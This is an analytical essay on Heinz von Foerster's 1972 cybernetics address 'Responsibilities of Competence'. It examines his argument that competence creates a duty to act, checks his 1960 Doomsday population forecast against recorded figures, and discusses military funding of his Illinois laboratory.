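# Heinz von Foerster's "Responsibilities of Competence" and the social responsibility of scientists

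## Von Foerster and the argument of the 1972 address

"Responsibilities of Competence" is a six-page essay by Heinz von Foerster (1911–2002), an Austrian-American physicist and an early figure in cybernetics. It began as a speech to the American Society for Cybernetics, and the *Journal of Cybernetics* printed it in 1972. Von Foerster argues that people with the skill to help with the gravest problems of their time are obliged to do so, and he tells his audience that they have that skill. He is concerned with the harm that scientists could prevent but do not, whereas debates about the social responsibility of scientists often focus on the harm that research may do once it leaves the laboratory.

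Cybernetics is the study of regulation, feedback and communication in machines, living things and societies. Regulation means keeping a system near a goal by sensing its state and correcting it. A thermostat, for example, compares a room's temperature with the setting and switches the heating on or off, which changes the temperature it senses next. This return of an effect to its own cause is feedback. *A Brief History of Cybernetics in the United States* (Umpleby, 2008) traces the field to a series of conferences that the Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation sponsored in New York between 1946 and 1953, where mathematicians, engineers, physiologists and anthropologists discussed circular causes in biology and society. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in his 1948 book *Cybernetics*, and von Foerster proposed that the conferences adopt the name.

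According to the University of Illinois Distributed Museum's *Heinz von Foerster*, von Foerster studied mathematics, logic and physics in Vienna, spent the war years in Berlin and Silesia, and took his doctorate in physics in 1944. In 1949 he travelled to the United States with a paper on the molecular basis of memory. Warren McCulloch, a neuropsychiatrist who chaired the Macy conferences, liked the paper and helped him get a post at the University of Illinois, where he ran a laboratory for electron tubes. In 1958, with Air Force money, he opened the Biological Computer Laboratory (BCL), which he directed until he retired in the mid-1970s. Umpleby, who took his doctorate at Illinois, calls it the leading American centre for cybernetics in those years.

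The American Society for Cybernetics was founded in 1964, eleven years after the Macy meetings ended. Umpleby attributes the timing to the Cold War, when the Soviet government was funding cybernetics generously and some officials in Washington began to fear a "cybernetics gap". He records in *ASC History* that the society's first directors included men from the Central Intelligence Agency, the Atomic Energy Commission and IBM. Von Foerster was an honorary founder and chaired the board for a number of years, so his 1972 address on the responsibilities of cyberneticians was to colleagues in a society he had helped to run.

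Von Foerster gave the address on December 9, 1971, as the keynote of the American Society for Cybernetics' fall conference in Washington, and the essay was printed in 1972. A footnote to the reprint in *Understanding Understanding* (2003), a collection of his papers, gives the date of the speech and places the essay in volume 2, number 2 of the journal. The University of Illinois Archives' *Ricardo B. Uribe Papers, 1948-1997*, a catalogue of a colleague's papers, dates that issue to April–June 1972. The footnote describes the essay as "adapted" from the speech, so the printed text may differ from what the audience heard. According to the society's *Past Events*, the theme of the meeting was cybernetic techniques in brain research and education, which probably explains why brains and schools come first among the problems he sets his listeners.

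### Hard sciences and soft problems

Von Foerster opened with a joke that he then treated seriously. At an earlier symposium he had proposed what he now called his Theorem Number One: the deeper the problem one ignores, the better one's chances of fame and success. The British cybernetician Stafford Beer gave it that title, a generosity von Foerster (1979) acknowledged in *Cybernetics of Cybernetics*. In the address, he added a second theorem: "The hard sciences are successful because they deal with the soft problems". He went on to say that sociology, psychology and the other soft sciences struggle because they have to deal with the hard problems.

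The link between the two theorems is reduction, the practice of explaining a system by breaking it into parts. A scientist who finds a system too complex keeps dividing it until at least one piece makes sense. Von Foerster remarks that this "inevitably leads to success", which is true because the scientist stops only on succeeding. But by then the scientist is no longer studying the original system. That is why he thinks the second theorem could follow from the first, since a physicist who set out to understand a whole and became famous for understanding a piece has ignored the deeper problem.

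Sociologists, psychologists, anthropologists and linguists cannot do the same, he argues, because they would lose their subject. Their systems are non-linear. The behaviour of the whole is not a sum of what the parts do separately, and its main features lie in the interactions between them. Someone who interviewed a married couple separately for a week would still not know how their marriage worked. In a talk at the University of Colorado nine months earlier, reprinted in the same collection, von Foerster made a related complaint about scientific method in general. He said it rests on two assumptions. The first is that rules observed in the past will hold in the future. The second, which gets less attention, is that nearly everything in the universe is irrelevant to the effect under study. Investigators who look for the one necessary and sufficient cause have to keep narrowing the effect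 until they find such a cause.

This is a caricature of physics, though a useful one. Physicists also look for the laws by which pieces act on one another, and then they put the pieces back together, which is how astronomers calculate an orbit. Von Foerster mentions the three-body problem later in the address, and it counts against his second theorem. When three masses move under gravity, the parts and the law are fully known, yet no simple general formula gives their motion. The hard sciences therefore face hard problems of interaction too. But he needs only the weaker claim that in some systems that matter to everybody, knowledge of the parts in isolation adds little to knowledge of the whole. The three-body problem is evidence for that claim.

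Von Foerster says that by 1971 the problems of the soft sciences had become everyone's: corruption, psychological disturbance, cultural erosion, and the breakdown of communication. He proposes applying "the competences gained in the hard sciences" to these problems without the method of reduction. He adds that the idea is not new, since cybernetics has done this from the start. Competence in the address therefore has a fairly specific meaning, the skill in dealing with regulation and computation that cyberneticians have gained from the hard sciences. He tells a story about a demon instead of listing these skills.

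### Maxwell's demon and the Turing machine

Von Foerster asked the society who looks after cybernetics, since astronomers have the muse Urania and farmers have Demeter. He said that one night a funny little creature had appeared on his desk, introduced itself as Maxwell's demon, and vanished.

The demon comes from a thought experiment by the nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell. The demon guards a tiny opening between two containers of gas, one hot and one cool. The temperature of a gas reflects the average energy of motion of its molecules, but in either container some molecules move faster than the average and others slower. The demon opens the hole only to let fast molecules out of the cool container and slow molecules out of the hot one. The cool gas gets cooler and the hot gas hotter, although heat left to itself always flows from hot to cool.

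The demon seems to break the Second Law of Thermodynamics, which holds that the entropy of an isolated system (roughly, its disorder, or the share of its energy that has become useless for work) never falls. Von Foerster answers that the demon needs a flashlight, because in a container at a single temperature everything glows alike and the demon cannot see the molecules coming. The flashlight's battery runs down, which adds more entropy than the sorting removes, so the law holds. Von Foerster concludes that the demon can still slow the loss of usable energy, and he thinks living organisms do the same. As regulators, they are "entropy retarders". But the loss is slower only in comparison with running the battery down for nothing, since an unused battery would have kept its energy.

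Von Foerster calls the demon the "paradigm for regulation", but it is a slightly inexact illustration. A thermostat holds a room near a set temperature, whereas the demon has no set value and drives two temperatures apart. It does sense, compare and act, though, and von Foerster wants those features for his next claim, that the demon is the functional equivalent of a universal Turing machine.

A Turing machine is an imaginary computer that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It works on a long tape of squares, each of which may hold a symbol. At each step it reads one square, and a fixed table of rules determines, from what it reads and its internal state, which symbol it writes, which state it enters next, and whether it moves one square forward or back. A *universal* Turing machine can do the work of any other Turing machine if its tape holds a description of that machine.

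Von Foerster defines computation broadly, as any mechanism for ordering, and he defines order in terms of descriptions. Let A be an arrangement of things, and let L(A) be the length of a description from which a universal Turing machine can produce A. This length depends on the language, and if L₁(A) < L₂(A), the first language reveals more order in A than the second. To compare arrangements, he uses the length of the shortest possible description, L\*. Rearranging A₁ into A₂ has increased the order if L\*(A₂) < L\*(A₁). A row of a thousand coins, all heads up, takes a few words to describe, whereas a row tossed at random usually needs a list about as long as the row. He suggests that organisms can improve their descriptions, by developing sensors and nerve codes that fit their surroundings better, or change the arrangement, by altering their surroundings to fit them, or do both.

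Then come the two lists on which he rests the equivalence.

| Step | Turing machine | Maxwell's demon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads a symbol, *x* | Reads the speed, *v*, of an approaching molecule |
| 2 | Compares *x* with its internal state, *z* | Compares the molecule's energy, *mv*²/2, with the average energy in the cooler container, whose temperature *T* counts as the internal state |
| 3 | Writes an output symbol, *y* | Opens the door if the molecule's energy is above the average, and otherwise keeps it shut |
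| 4 | Goes from state *z* to a new state, *z*′ | Goes from *T* to a new, cooler *T*′ |
| 5 | Starts again with a new symbol | Starts again with a new molecule |

Von Foerster says this completes his proof. The lists do match, and they show that both devices run a loop of reading, comparing, acting and changing state. But many simpler devices run the same loop. A vending machine, for example, reads a coin, compares the total so far with the price, releases a can if the total is high enough, and waits for the next coin.

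A Turing machine's distinctive feature is that it can write on its tape, move back and reread what it wrote, which gives it a memory without a fixed limit. Von Foerster's five steps omit movement along the tape; a new input just arrives. He makes the Turing machine match the demon by leaving out part of it. The demon's steps give him nowhere to store a result and look it up later. The gas can't serve as a tape that keeps a record, even though he rearranges its molecules and they eventually return to the door, because they return in an order he doesn't control and after collisions have changed their speeds. The demon also can't be programmed, whereas a universal machine must be able to take in the description of any other machine and behave accordingly. He always applies the same test, and the state he consults is a fact about the gas that serves only as a threshold.

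The comparison evidently interested others in the field. A year later, the same journal published Richard Laing's "A Note on Maxwell's Demon and Universal Computation", which the University of Illinois Archives list next to von Foerster's essay.

The ethical conclusion does not depend on the equivalence between the demon and a universal machine. It requires only that there are grave problems, that cyberneticians know something that would help, and that people who can help are obliged to. But the equivalence would help show that cyberneticians have the relevant knowledge. If regulating, computing and slowing entropy really were one activity, skill with computers would already be skill in regulating anything, including a society, and the audience's fitness for the task would follow almost by definition. Without the equivalence, someone has to show that people who are good with circuits and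 automata are also competent with schools or populations. Von Foerster may have noticed this gap, since near the end he says that cyberneticians "supposedly" have the competence to attack these problems.

### Four problems, counted in brains

Von Foerster sorts his problems by the number of brains involved: one, two, many or all, much as physicists speak of one-body, two-body and three-body problems. Each of the four short sections begins with "It is clear", and the only data in them is a single figure for sunlight.

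The one-brain problem is the science of the brain. A theory of the brain has to come from a brain, so a complete theory must account for its own writing. Physicists don't face this problem, because they describe a world from which they have removed the observer. Von Foerster's third theorem is therefore that people write the laws of nature, but "the laws of biology must write themselves". This demand is fair for a complete theory, since theorising is one of the things brains do, but an account of vision or sleep could explain a great deal without meeting it. Von Foerster expects an objection from Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains truths it cannot prove. He answers that two associates of his laboratory, Lars Löfgren and Gotthard Günther, had shown that Gödel's result does not affect self-reference and self-explanation, but he does not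 give their reasoning. He seems to be right on this narrow point, because a theory can describe the brain that produced it without proving every truth about itself. His later work, which he named second-order cybernetics, focused on including the observer in the description.

Von Foerster treats education as involving two brains, a teacher's and a pupil's, and here he borrows a distinction from the theory of automata. A trivial machine's output is determined by its input alone, while a non-trivial machine's output also depends on an internal state, which earlier steps have changed. A doorbell is trivial because each push produces one ring. A lamp with a pull cord is non-trivial in a small way, because the same pull turns it on or off depending on whether it is already on. Both kinds of machine are deterministic, but if a non-trivial machine has enough hidden states, an outside observer cannot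 in practice predict what it will do.

Von Foerster charges that schools turn nontrivial machines into trivial ones. Children arrive unpredictable, he argues, and an education system "geared to generate predictable citizens" removes the inner states that make them so. His evidence is examinations, which consist of what he calls illegitimate questions, those whose answers are already known. He would rather have pupils learn to ask legitimate questions, whose answers nobody knows. In an example from the Colorado talk, a pupil asked when Napoleon was born passes by answering 1769 but fails by answering "seven years before the Declaration of Independence," even though the second answer gives the same year and requires a subtraction.

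The example shows a bad examiner, but it doesn't necessarily count against examinations, because competence consists partly of reliable answers to known questions. This objection bears on the whole address. A patient wants the anaesthetist to give the same correct dose for the same weight every time, and medical schools work to ensure this. Von Foerster accepted in Colorado that people do well to trivialise their surroundings, from toasters to farmland, but he thought it dangerous for them to trivialise themselves. He never says how anyone could acquire the competence he prizes without doing so to some extent.

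Von Foerster's many-brain problem is society. He treats apathy, distrust, violence and powerlessness as symptoms of a "participatory crisis", which he attributes to newspapers and broadcasters addressing a public that cannot answer. "The feedback loop is missing", he argues, so the system is out of control. He thought cybernetics could supply a "universally accessible social input device", and he was soon drafting a proposal for a computer system along those lines. "Missing" is too strong for a country with elections, strikes, lawsuits, letters to the editor and, in 1971, very large demonstrations. It would have been better to complain that these channels are slow and coarse. He also assumes too quickly that providing a channel would solve the problem. Feedback works only if someone acts on it, and distrust and powerlessness persist even though most people in rich countries now carry a device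 that lets them answer almost anyone.

For all brains together, the problem is humanity, which von Foerster describes as unstable and heading for a "singularity", an allusion to a population forecast he published in 1960. He says people ignore the signals about their own condition and so approach the singularity without brakes. In brackets, he worries about whether such information can still reach everyone in time for them to act on it. This is the most cybernetic point in the passage, since late feedback can be worse than none, as when someone keeps adjusting a shower that is slow to change temperature.

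Von Foerster's remedy is to "close the system" and hold population, economy and resources stable. For the first two he wants a "population servo" and an "economic servo", a servo being a device that corrects its own errors by feedback. Resources are different, because the Second Law of thermodynamics rules out running on a closed stock of usable energy for ever. Humanity therefore has to draw on the sun, whose radiation he puts at about 2 × 10¹⁴ kilowatts, close to what the Earth intercepts. That would spare both fossil fuels and living things for later generations. He wants the loop of information closed and the flow of energy left open, which are compatible aims. The harder question about a population servo is who would choose the number it holds, and how it would correct a couple who want another child. He says only that the planet has enough mental resources to build one.

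### "Competence implies responsibilities"

The last paragraphs return to the first theorem. Von Foerster says that people who want fame and success may ignore how deep these problems are, but cyberneticians could aim higher and go "quietly" about solving them. If they want to keep their scientific credibility, he argues, they must begin with themselves, by forming a worldwide society that is less a society *for* cybernetics than one that "functions cybernetically". The anthropologist Margaret Mead had already urged something like this at the society's first conference, where, as Umpleby relates, she suggested that cyberneticians apply what they knew about communication to the way they communicated with one another. Von Foerster takes his slogan, "Cyberneticians of the world, unite!", from the physicist Dennis Gabor. He supports it by arguing that regulation depends on communication, that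 a goal depends on regulation, and that the word "society" means nothing where people have no goal. The second step seems backwards, since a regulator ordinarily needs its goal first. Perhaps he meant that a society doesn't really have a goal unless it can steer towards it.

Von Foerster then states the principle that gives the essay its title, "Competence implies responsibilities", and his only argument for it is a comparison with a doctor at the scene of an accident. He says cyberneticians can no longer be "knowing spectators at a global disaster" and must share what competence they have by communicating and cooperating. He calls this the only way to meet their responsibilities, which he describes as both social and individual. He does not say what members of the audience should do when they return to work, how much of their careers they should give to this duty, or what happens when two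 competent people disagree about the solution.

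## Does competence create a duty to act?

Von Foerster never set out his reasoning in steps, but it amounts to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Society faces grave problems that concern everyone.
2. These are problems of regulation.
3. Cyberneticians are competent in regulation.
4. Whoever can help in an emergency must act.
5. So cyberneticians must act.

Few people would have disputed the first premise in 1971, and few would now, though they would list different problems. The other three are harder to accept. The conclusion also follows only if "regulation" means the same thing in the second and third premises.

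### Whose goal does the regulator serve?

A regulator needs a goal before it can correct anything. If two people share a room and one wants it at 18 degrees and the other at 23, a better thermostat won't settle their disagreement. Corruption, which von Foerster put on his list of problems, also involves conflicting goals rather than a regulator that has drifted off target. It benefits the official and the people who pay the bribes, and they may be the ones who would have to approve any new system of control. An epidemic is much closer to a regulation problem because almost everyone wants it to end. If a health ministry learns of new cases three weeks late, someone who understands delayed feedback can help.

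Von Foerster treated the choice of goal as secondary even in population, the problem he knew best. In 1960 he and two colleagues in electrical engineering, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in the journal *Science*. They proposed a "peoplo-stat" to hold the world's population at a chosen level, and wrote that finding the right level was "of secondary importance". The main problem was how to keep the population at whatever level was chosen. This order of work is right for an engineer, since the designer of a thermostat doesn't need to know what temperature the customer likes, but in politics the number comes first because it determines how many children people may have. The means they listed included legislation and heavy taxes on families with more than two children, which would weigh most on poor parents.

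The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas had warned in *Technology and Science as "Ideology"* (1968) that modern governments were recasting practical questions, about how people want to live together, as technical questions for experts, thereby removing them from public discussion. This is the charge of technocracy, or rule by experts, and it is easy to make against a population servo.

China later came close to building one. At the end of the 1970s Song Jian, a specialist in missile guidance, applied control theory to the birth rate and calculated that the country's ideal population a century later would be around 650 to 700 million. In *Just One Child* (2008), the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh argues that his projections played a large part in the leadership's decision in 1980 to limit most couples to one child. Other scholars give more weight to the politicians, and point out that Chinese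 birth rates had already fallen steeply in the 1970s. Local officials enforced the limit with fines and at times with forced abortions and sterilisations, and couples had almost no way to object.

The address contains a reply. Von Foerster complained in 1971 that the public could not answer the people who addressed it, and he wanted to give every citizen a way to do so. By that standard the Chinese policy was bad cybernetics, because citizens received orders and had very little way to respond. His later rule about increasing the number of choices would also count against it. So he was not asking for government by cyberneticians, and on this point he had moved somewhat away from the 1960 paper.

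But citizens may want to say either that a policy isn't working or that they don't want its goal. Any sensible regulator welcomes the first message. Citizens can send the second through a suggestion box, but nothing obliges the people who empty it to change course, whereas voters in an election can remove them. Von Foerster doesn't say whether his input device would let citizens change the goal or only report on progress towards it. Unless they can change the goal, the charge of technocracy stands. If they can, the second premise becomes a modest claim that is probably true: many grave problems are partly problems of regulation, and cyberneticians may be able to help with that part once other people have settled the goal through debate.

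### The Doomsday forecast

Norbert Wiener had rejected the third premise long before von Foerster relied on it. In the introduction to *Cybernetics*, he recalled that the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson had urged him to turn to social problems. He agreed that the problems were urgent, but he did not expect the work to have "an appreciable therapeutic effect in the present diseases of society". His statistical methods needed long runs of data gathered under steady conditions, and societies change too fast for that.

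The Doomsday paper used data covering nearly two thousand years. It is the best test of von Foerster's own competence with a social problem, because it made a forecast with a date.

The model starts from ordinary growth. If each person adds to the population at a constant net rate *a*, then d*N*/d*t* = *aN*, and the population doubles at fixed intervals. Biologists often assume that *a* falls as *N* rises, because crowded animals compete for food, so that the curve flattens out. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot argued that human beings are different because they communicate. They form coalitions, until humanity resembles a single player in a game against nature, and a bigger coalition plays better. The authors therefore let the rate rise with the population, *a* = *a*₀*N*^(1/*k*), where *a*₀ and *k* are constants to be found from the data. This gives

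*N* = *K* / (*t*₀ − *t*)^*k*

where *K* is another constant and *t*₀ is the date at which *N* becomes infinite. They fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit had *K* = 1.79 × 10¹¹, *k* = 0.99 and *t*₀ = 2026.87, with a margin of 5.5 years either side. Because *k* is so close to 1, the population doubles each time the period left before *t*₀ halves. The typical gap between the curve and the estimates was about 7 per cent, which is impressive for such patchy data.

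The decimal .87 falls in mid-November, but the margin of error makes the choice of day meaningless. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the date was a joke.

The formula is easy to check. In the middle of 2000 there were 26.37 years left. Raising that to the power 0.99 gives about 25.5, and dividing 179 billion by 25.5 gives a population of 7.0 billion. The table compares the formula's results for 2000 and two other years with the midyear figures in the World Bank's *Population, Total for World*.

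| Year | Years left before *t*₀ | Formula (billions) | Recorded (billions) | Formula ÷ recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 51.37 | 3.6 | 4.06 | 0.89 |
| 2000 | 26.37 | 7.0 | 6.16 | 1.14 |
| 2020 | 6.37 | 28.6 | 7.85 | 3.6 |

The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the projections were fairly accurate until about 1993. That is generous, since in 1975 the world already had 12 per cent more people than the formula predicted. On the World Bank's figures, the formula matched the real population in 1993, but only because the formula's growth was speeding up while real growth was slowing down. For decades the population had exceeded the forecast, and because this error was in the alarming direction, it made the forecast look better than it was. Umpleby published a note in *Science* in 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13,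 2026; Is it Really Coming?* puts the population ahead of the formula as late as 1994.

The growth rate showed earlier that the formula was failing. By the formula, it should have been about 1.6 per cent a year in 1963 and then climbed without limit, to more than 15 per cent in 2020. The actual rate peaked in 1963 at just over 2 per cent and was below 1 per cent by 2020 (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026, *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*). So the supposed mechanism, in which more people means faster growth, stopped working three years after the paper came out, although its population totals looked plausible for another thirty years.

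The date forecast for Doomsday has now passed. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which draws on United Nations projections, puts the population on 1 July 2026 at 8.30 billion and its growth this year at 0.83 per cent. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure of 8.2 billion and projects a peak of 10.6 billion in 2092. The United Nations (2024) expected a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reports that, according to one analysis, humanity is probably already having too few children to replace itself. The forecast was more than a few years early, because the formula still gives nearly 27 billion people for 2025 if *t*₀ moves to the far end of its margin and the other constants stay the same.

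How much this should count against von Foerster depends partly on whether he meant the prediction seriously, and he may not have. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with him and says it was tongue-in-cheek, meant to show that projecting a fixed model forward is hopeless and to urge people to act before the planet's limits forced them to. The paper's subtitle says only that the population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown", and nobody can seriously expect an infinite population. But when demographers and mathematicians attacked the work in letters to *Science*, von Foerster and his coauthors defended both the mathematics and the conclusions. *Time* magazine took the equations to be "earnest and scholarly". Eleven years later, von Foerster told the American Society for Cybernetics that humanity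 was heading for a singularity without brakes and used this as a reason for his audience to act, so he was apparently serious about the instability even though the date was a joke.

Another defence is that a good warning can make its own prediction false, because people hear it and act differently. That is unlikely here, because growth peaked too soon after the paper for the paper to have had much influence.

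According to the 1960 paper, a steady population required cutting the birth rate to about half. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, notes that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. This is awkward for von Foerster, because something very like the correction he wanted took place mostly without a central device to apply it. Governments and charities helped by supplying contraceptives and schooling, and some governments used force, but much of the fall came from couples deciding separately that they wanted fewer children. Cohen criticizes von Foerster for not allowing for this. Von Foerster had written that people could take control of their numbers, but he expected them to need a control mechanism to do it. His model has a positive feedback from numbers to growth but no negative one, which is a strange omission for a cybernetician.

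Population experts had made a better forecast than von Foerster's. A 1958 report by United Nations demographers projected about 6.3 billion people for 2000, much closer to the recorded 6.16 billion than his 7.0 billion. Demographers already knew that in country after country birth rates had fallen some decades after death rates did, and they expected the same to happen elsewhere. Their expertise was in one of the "soft" sciences that von Foerster thought needed help from the hard ones. A single forecast can't settle what cyberneticians in general are good for, but this one is evidence against the way he used the word "competence". He knew a great deal about feedback, but that didn't make up for knowing too little about families.

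### The doctor at the accident

The remaining premise is that anyone who can help in an emergency must act. Von Foerster supports it only with a comparison to a doctor at an accident. Lawmakers and medical bodies have considered in some detail whether such a doctor must help, and they disagree.

French law comes closest to von Foerster's view. Article 223-6 of the penal code punishes anyone who deliberately fails to help a person in danger when they could have helped, or called for help, without risk to themselves or others. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €75,000. Section 323c of the German criminal code creates a similar offence, with a maximum of one year in prison, where help was necessary and the person could reasonably be expected to give it. Both laws apply to everyone, and they require more of a doctor than of an accountant only because the doctor can do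 more to help.

Neither English law nor the law of most American states imposes a general duty to rescue a stranger. In *Hurley v. Eddingfield* (1901), the Supreme Court of Indiana rejected a claim against a family doctor who had refused, without giving a reason, to visit a dying patient, though a messenger had offered the fee and no other doctor was available. Vermont has required people to give reasonable help since 1967, but the penalty is a fine of up to $100. Professional codes impose some of the duties that the law does not. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in Britain, requires them to offer help in an emergency, taking account of their own safety, their competence and the other care available. The American Medical Association leaves physicians free to choose whom they serve, "except in emergencies".

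So von Foerster's principle is closer to medical ethics than to criminal law, and in the British code competence both supports the duty to act and limits it. A dermatologist at a car crash should stop the bleeding and call an ambulance, but not attempt surgery. Similarly, after the Doomsday forecast, a cybernetician might well conclude that the responsible course was to consult a demographer.

A better argument for the premise appeared at about the same time. In "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", written in November 1971 and published the next year, the philosopher Peter Singer argued that if people can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do it. Someone who walks past a child drowning in a shallow pond, for example, should wade in even if it ruins their clothes. Singer thought it made no difference whether the child was ten yards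 or ten thousand miles away, or whether millions of other people could help too. If he is right, the size and distance of a "global disaster" don't excuse the competent from acting. But his principle applies only to people who can prevent the harm, and it is less clear how to prevent a global disaster than how to get a child out of a pond.

The remedy for a social problem is usually uncertain. In "Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning" (1973), the urban planners Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber pointed out that a planner can't build a motorway to see whether it works and then remove it, because people will already have moved house. A mistaken remedy may be worse than none, so the case for acting depends on the odds of success and on how easily the action can be undone. A doctor's duty to treat is similarly limited to treatment that has a reasonable chance of doing more good than harm.

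Consent is the larger difference. Doctors treat an unconscious stranger on the assumption that the stranger would agree, and they must stop if a conscious adult with a clear mind refuses. Members of a society can say whether they want the treatment, but they will disagree, and a population servo can't be applied only to those who say yes. A society also usually has time to ask for a second opinion before relying on a cybernetician, while a person bleeding at the roadside needs whoever happens to be there. Finally, the duty von Foerster describes has no obvious end, whereas the doctor's ends when the ambulance arrives.

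A weaker duty survives these objections. People with relevant knowledge should look into the problem, say what they know and how sure they are, and offer their help on terms that others can refuse. They have no authority to impose a solution, but they should not stay silent about a danger because they would rather get on with a paper.

### What Wiener refused to do

All this concerns a duty to act, which is an obligation to use one's skill to help, whether or not one caused the problem. Scientists can also have a responsibility for consequences, which is an obligation to foresee and answer for what others do with their work. Wiener's best-known public act was about responsibility for consequences.

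During the war, Wiener developed a mathematical method for predicting an aircraft's path so that gunners could aim at where it would be. Afterwards, a researcher at an aircraft company developing guided missiles asked him for a copy of his report on the method. Wiener refused, and *The Atlantic Monthly* printed his letter in January 1947 under the title "A Scientist Rebels". He wrote that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, nobody could assume that supplying scientific information was innocent. He believed guided missiles could only be used to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately. He admitted that the company could get the report elsewhere with some effort, which made his refusal largely a protest. But he added that he did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

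The philosopher Heather Douglas gives a fuller account of this kind of responsibility in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009). She starts from the general standard that people are reckless if they knowingly run an unreasonable risk of harming others, and negligent if they fail to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. She holds scientists to this standard too, though they sometimes claim an exemption because their job is to find the truth. Knowledge is valuable, she argues, but it doesn't outweigh every other good. She expects scientists to foresee only what their colleagues could have foreseen. They could leave the whole task of weighing these risks to outside supervisors, but then they would lose much of their freedom to direct their own research. Wiener's case was easy by this standard, because the man who wanted the report worked on missiles and the likely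 use was plain.

Douglas also holds scientists responsible for the foreseeable effects of being wrong. The more harm a false claim would do, the more evidence they need before making it. By that standard, von Foerster's forecast looks worse than it does when judged only as arithmetic. People who believed that humanity would be "squeezed to death" within a few generations would find harsh limits on births reasonable, and he and his coauthors had listed legislation and punitive taxes among the remedies.

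A scientist can meet one of the two obligations without meeting the other. A physicist who turns down weapons work and spends forty years studying the optics of beetles' wings meets Wiener's standard but ignores von Foerster's. An agronomist who rushes an untested pesticide to a famine has met the duty to act but may have been negligent. The obligations can also conflict. Wiener's mathematics of prediction was useful for filtering noise out of any signal, so a scientist who withholds such work from the military may withhold it from civilians too.

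"Responsibilities of Competence" contains no refusal like the one in Wiener's letter. Von Foerster, who had accepted military grants for years, tells his audience to share their skill, communicate and cooperate, but gives no rule for deciding when to withhold a skill. His principle could even support the work that Wiener refused. An engineer in 1971 who knew how to guide a missile and thought a Soviet attack was the gravest danger facing Americans could have quoted "Competence implies responsibilities" as a reason to keep building missiles.

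## Military money and the Vietnam years at his laboratory

The armed forces paid for most of the projects at von Foerster's laboratory. *A Brief History of the BCL* (Müller, 2000) lists the 25 grants and contracts that supported it between 1958 and 1974. Seventeen were military: 15 from the Air Force and one each from the Navy and the Army. The list has no dollar amounts, so it doesn't show the military's share of the budget, but Müller also names the Air Force and the Navy as the main sponsors.

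| Sponsor | Awards | What they paid for |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 15 | Hearing, vision, speech analysis, many-valued logic, "mind-like" circuits, computers that answer questions |
| Navy | 1 | The first work on biological computers |
| Army | 1 | A notation for movement |
| Public Health Service | 2 | White blood cells; information in living systems |
| National Science Foundation | 2 | Networks that detect properties of objects |
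| NASA | 1 | Mechanising cognitive processes |
| Office of Education | 1 | Storing and retrieving information |
| Wenner-Gren Foundation | 1 | Cybernetics in anthropology |
| POINT | 1 | The course book *Cybernetics of Cybernetics* |

In the summer of 1968, when half a million American troops were in Vietnam, five of the laboratory's seven active awards were military. When von Foerster gave the address in December 1971, only one award on the list was still active, and it came from the Air Force.

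Little of the laboratory's military-funded research looks like war work. Müller explains that in the 1950s and 1960s the Air Force and the Navy had enormous budgets for basic research with no military purpose, and he judges that the laboratory never supplied anything the military used or valued. He worked with von Foerster's help and from von Foerster's archive, so the Air Force's own files might give a different picture. But according to Hutchinson, in *"Nerve center" of the cybernetic world*, the Air Force was promoting bionics, the copying of biological processes in machines, with distant goals such as superhuman pilots. One of the laboratory's machines imitated the ear, using banks of parallel filters to pick out the frequencies in a sound. An Air Force medical laboratory paid for two studies of what the machine could do.

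Von Foerster had worked for a military sponsor before. Müller writes that until 1945 von Foerster did advanced basic research in physics in Germany, aimed at weapons for the Nazi regime, and that as far as anyone knows it produced nothing with a military use. Müller also writes that, contrary to the usual story, von Foerster never received his doctorate. He submitted a dissertation at Breslau in 1944 and took the examinations, but he could not produce the required proof of "Aryan" descent.

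### Draft resisters in the laboratory

By the late 1960s many Illinois students wanted the military off their campus. Prutzer (2017), in *Don Bitzer*, part of an online history of the laboratory, describes a sit-in against Dow Chemical, which made napalm for the war and recruited at the university. Seven students were expelled and 47 disciplined. Students also objected to ILLIAC IV, a supercomputer the university was designing with Pentagon money. Prutzer (2017), in *WUC, Page 15*, reports that nine thousand people marched to a Champaign park in October 1969 during the Moratorium, a national protest against the war.

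The BCL also relied on military money, yet antiwar students joined it. According to Hutchinson, the people who came included draft resisters, people struggling with mental illness or addiction, and women who found other engineering laboratories unwelcoming. Ricardo Uribe, an engineer, arrived in 1973 as a refugee from the military coup in Chile. Some of these people must have known who funded the laboratory. According to Prutzer, they were drawn by an education they felt the rest of the university was failing to give them.

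The best-known product of that education, *The Whole University Catalog*, got von Foerster into trouble. In 1968 a group of students asked him and the composer Herbert Brün for a course on heuristics, the study of how people find and solve problems, and 70 students enrolled that autumn. The first assignment was to list their desires in the order they would have to be met. Von Foerster had allowed a week for it, but the class discussed the answers for six weeks (Prutzer, 2018, *Metagames flyer*). The students then made the catalog, an unauthorised guide to the university in which each of them had a page to fill. It sold for a dollar, and the profits went to the university's Special Educational Opportunities Program.

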